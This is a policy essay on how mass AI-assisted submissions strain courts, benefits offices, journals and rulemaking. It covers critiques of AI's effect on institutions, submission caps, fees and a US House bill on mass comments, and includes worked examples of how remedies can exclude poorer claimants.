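The most sweeping warning comes from two Boston University law professors, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, who call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They think institutions depend on habits and shared rules that people learn from one another, and that AI damages these in three ways:

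- **Expertise.** Staff who hand work to AI lose their skills and stop passing them on. This happens even when the AI is right, and when it is wrong somebody has to find and repair the mistake.
- **Decisions.** AI removes the points at which people stop to think, object or explain. If an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up, and never whether there was a good reason.
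- **Relationships.** People who deal with software instead of one another have fewer chances to argue in good faith and build a shared purpose.

AI can do this damage without anyone intending harm. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* argues that AI mostly does it while working as intended.

The argument is mainly about institutions that use AI themselves, so it is a serious objection to an agency that answers appeals with a chatbot but a weak objection to a claimant who uses one to draft an appeal. Hartzog and Silbey don't measure any decline. Some of their claims about what AI can't do, such as produce truly original ideas, are already out of date, but their point about lost skills would hold even for a very capable system.

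Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied by asking what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. He argues that they describe how institutions should work, while many people face institutions that already fail them. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman disclosed that Claude helped draft his reply, according to Horwitz's Jotwell review of both papers. Horwitz thinks AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun.

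Perlman has the stronger argument when it comes to a person deciding whether to file. But imperfect AI help may still be worse for the institution than what it has now, and the institution can find out whether it is.

### Evidence that would settle it

**Do more people with valid claims win?** The number of successful claims matters more than the percentage. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims and 30% succeed, then later receives 1,500 and 26% succeed. Ninety more people won, as successes rose from 300 to 390, although the lower success rate can look like a decline in quality. If the original 1,000 claims still succeed at 30%, then 18% of the additional 500 succeeded. Deciding a sample of claims again would help show whether the additional 90 people deserved to win.

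**Do errors rise, and if so, which kind?** A rise in wrongful refusals means the surge is harming people with valid claims, while a rise in wrongful approvals means it is harming taxpayers, or readers who trust a bad paper.

An office can keep its average delay steady by handling simple claims first while complicated ones wait longer. The people who filed the complicated claims may need the money most, so the office should report delays separately for urgent cases and for people without representatives.

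Outcomes in US federal courts give some support to the view that the extra input reflects wider access, since people without lawyers now settle more often and lose less often. But nobody has measured whether judges make more mistakes in those cases, so the question is still open.

The answer probably also differs between a benefits office, which can pay every valid claim, and a journal with a fixed number of places.

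### What governments have done so far

Governments responded in 56% of the 84 suspected cases of AI-driven strain that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Most responses were small or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases (25%), governments introduced AI tools of their own, for example to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 (17%) they added *friction*, meaning a fee, cap, identity check or other hurdle that reduces submissions. In 13 (15%) they redesigned part of the service, as South Korea did with a tool that checks whether a cited court case number is genuine.

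Adding friction is the quickest of these remedies. Japanese officials blocked submissions to a consultation based on their internet address, and an office that already takes payments can raise a fee within weeks. Redesigning a service can take years and often requires new laws. Schmitz and colleagues think governments may fall back on friction whenever a surge arrives, because nothing else will be ready in time.

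They expect it to at least reduce volume. But many places forbid charging people to apply for welfare, and CAPTCHAs no longer reliably distinguish people from bots.

### Caps on authors

Journals and paper archives have more freedom to limit submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening* lists several new rules.

| Venue | Limit for each author | Start |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two submissions a month, as well as an older limit of three active at once | 1 October 2026 |
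| Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory | Three a year, with no more than two desk rejections | 1 January 2027, after a pilot from July 2026 |
| The Accounting Review | Eight first-round submissions in any 24 months | Already in force |
| Transactions on Machine Learning Research | A yearly quota that takes co-authors into account | 1 July 2026 |

Some of these limits are much stricter than others. arXiv's limit still allows 24 papers a year, so it affects only very prolific authors. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number two years earlier. California Management Review found its caps insufficient and added a submission fee in September 2026.

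arXiv has also added hurdles that don't depend on volume. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. The new rule may stop fraud, but it also makes things harder for an honest newcomer who knows nobody. arXiv can also suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, CERN Courier (2026) reports. That penalty is better aimed, because a careful author can use AI and avoid it.

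### Can a cap improve what authors send?

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* argues that a cap can raise quality as well as reduce volume. An author who can submit only two papers will presumably leave out the weakest. The journal benefits from this judgement without having to detect AI or assess the papers itself.

Suppose each author has *M* drafts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit *K* of them. If authors choose their best drafts, the expected average quality of what they submit is:

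1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

If an author can submit only two papers and picks the best two of four drafts, their average quality is 0.70. If AI helps the author produce ten drafts, the average for the best two rises to 0.86, and reviewers still receive only two papers. Without a cap, an author could submit all ten, and the average would be 0.50.

For this to work, authors only need to know which of their own papers is better. There is some evidence that they do. At one conference, authors' rankings of their papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Authors don't need a realistic view of their chances of acceptance. At a different conference, in computer science, the typical author predicted a 70% chance when the true rate was about 25%.

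A fee also makes authors choose which drafts to submit, but it deters some authors more than others. Suppose each author has eight drafts, and a fee reduces submissions to an average of two per author. If the fee deters everyone equally, the average quality of submissions is 0.875, slightly better than the 0.833 under a cap, because an author with an unusually good batch can send more than two. But if half the authors mind the fee twice as much, perhaps because they pay it themselves, that half stops submitting in the model. The others send four papers each, and average quality falls to 0.75.

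The argument depends on authors having several finished drafts to choose from. If they finish papers one at a time, they have to guess whether a better one will come later, and the gain from a cap may be smaller. The model also has only one place to submit, whereas real authors can send their leftover papers to another journal, which then has to read them. Because the model measures only the average quality of the papers reviewers read, it leaves out the loss when a cap excludes a prolific author's third excellent paper.

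If a limit counts every listed author, a professor with five students could use up her allowance on papers with three of them, and the other two might have to publish without her or wait a year.

Caps would do much less for courts and benefits offices, because most claimants have only one claim and can't choose their best one to submit. If 10,000 people each send a single appeal, a limit of two per person removes none of the appeals.

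### The House bill on mass comments

In July 2026, Representative Clay Higgins introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require federal agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment on a proposed rule. Agencies would also have to label comments that belong to an organised mass campaign and publish a policy for handling mass and computer-generated comments.

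The original bill would have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment, with a count of the rest. If 5,000 people adapted a template and one added a paragraph about her own farm, the public might never have seen that paragraph. The committee chairman's replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), leaves that option out. Both versions state that the bill doesn't affect how an agency considers mass comments.

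The House oversight committee approved the amended bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1. But Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that he had changed the text to address the minority's concerns. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the committee vote as the latest step, and the bill still has to pass both the House and the Senate.

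The bill would do little about gradual damage from sincere commenters, because they would pass the human check and don't belong to an organised campaign. Its most useful part may be a GAO report, due within two years, that would have to estimate how common computer-generated comments are and how they affect rules.

### When the remedy does the damage

A remedy can make an institution worse at its job while its figures improve. For example, a hypothetical office might introduce an application fee that deters 5% of better-off applicants and 40% of poorer ones, whether or not their claims are valid.

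| | Better-off | Poorer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications before the fee | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims before | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Applications after the fee | 475 | 300 | 775 |
| Valid claims after | 285 | 180 | 465 |
| Valid share, before and after | 60% | 60% | 60% |

After the fee, the office receives 135 fewer valid claims, and 120 of the missing claims are from poorer people. Managers might still conclude that the fee worked, because total applications fall by 22.5% and the valid share stays at 60%. The office would notice the loss only if it counted valid claims by group and compared them with the years before the fee. It could group applicants by the average income of their neighbourhood, which avoids adding an income question to the form.

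Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction generally does most to deter people who are poor, vulnerable or less comfortable with computers. An online identity check may stop a pensioner who has no smartphone from applying. Identity systems can also make applying easier, because they let the office fill in details it already holds, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend them for the most exposed services. The office could count the people who reach the check but never finish, by age and type of device, to help judge which effect is larger.

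Dismissing responses in bulk saves the most time but discards the most information. Schmitz and colleagues report that German and Japanese authorities have both dismissed consultation responses this way. An agency that plans to do so should first read a random sample of the responses it will discard, though the sample can miss important comments. If staff read 300 of 10,000 responses and find no new point, up to about 1% of the responses, or 100 comments, could still contain one, and any of those comments might have changed the rule.

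AI triage, where software sorts submissions before staff read them, can make mistakes that staff never see. Suppose a tool rejects 400 claims. If staff check only the claims it passed, they won't learn whether any of the 400 were valid. If they read a random sample of 100 rejected claims and find 8 valid ones, the tool probably rejected about 32 valid claims in total. The office should also run this check separately for groups such as people writing in a second language.

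Hartzog and Silbey's concern about lost skills applies here. Staff who have relied on the tool for years may no longer be good at spotting its errors. An office could test this by having staff decide some cases without AI each month and checking whether they do as well as they did before it adopted the tool.

A remedy's effects should be easier to measure than AI's, because the institution chooses when and where to introduce the remedy. A benefits agency could introduce a fee or a triage tool in half of its regional offices, chosen at random, and wait six months before extending it to the rest. If valid claims from poorer areas fell only at the offices that had the remedy, it would be the likely cause, and the agency could still withdraw it.
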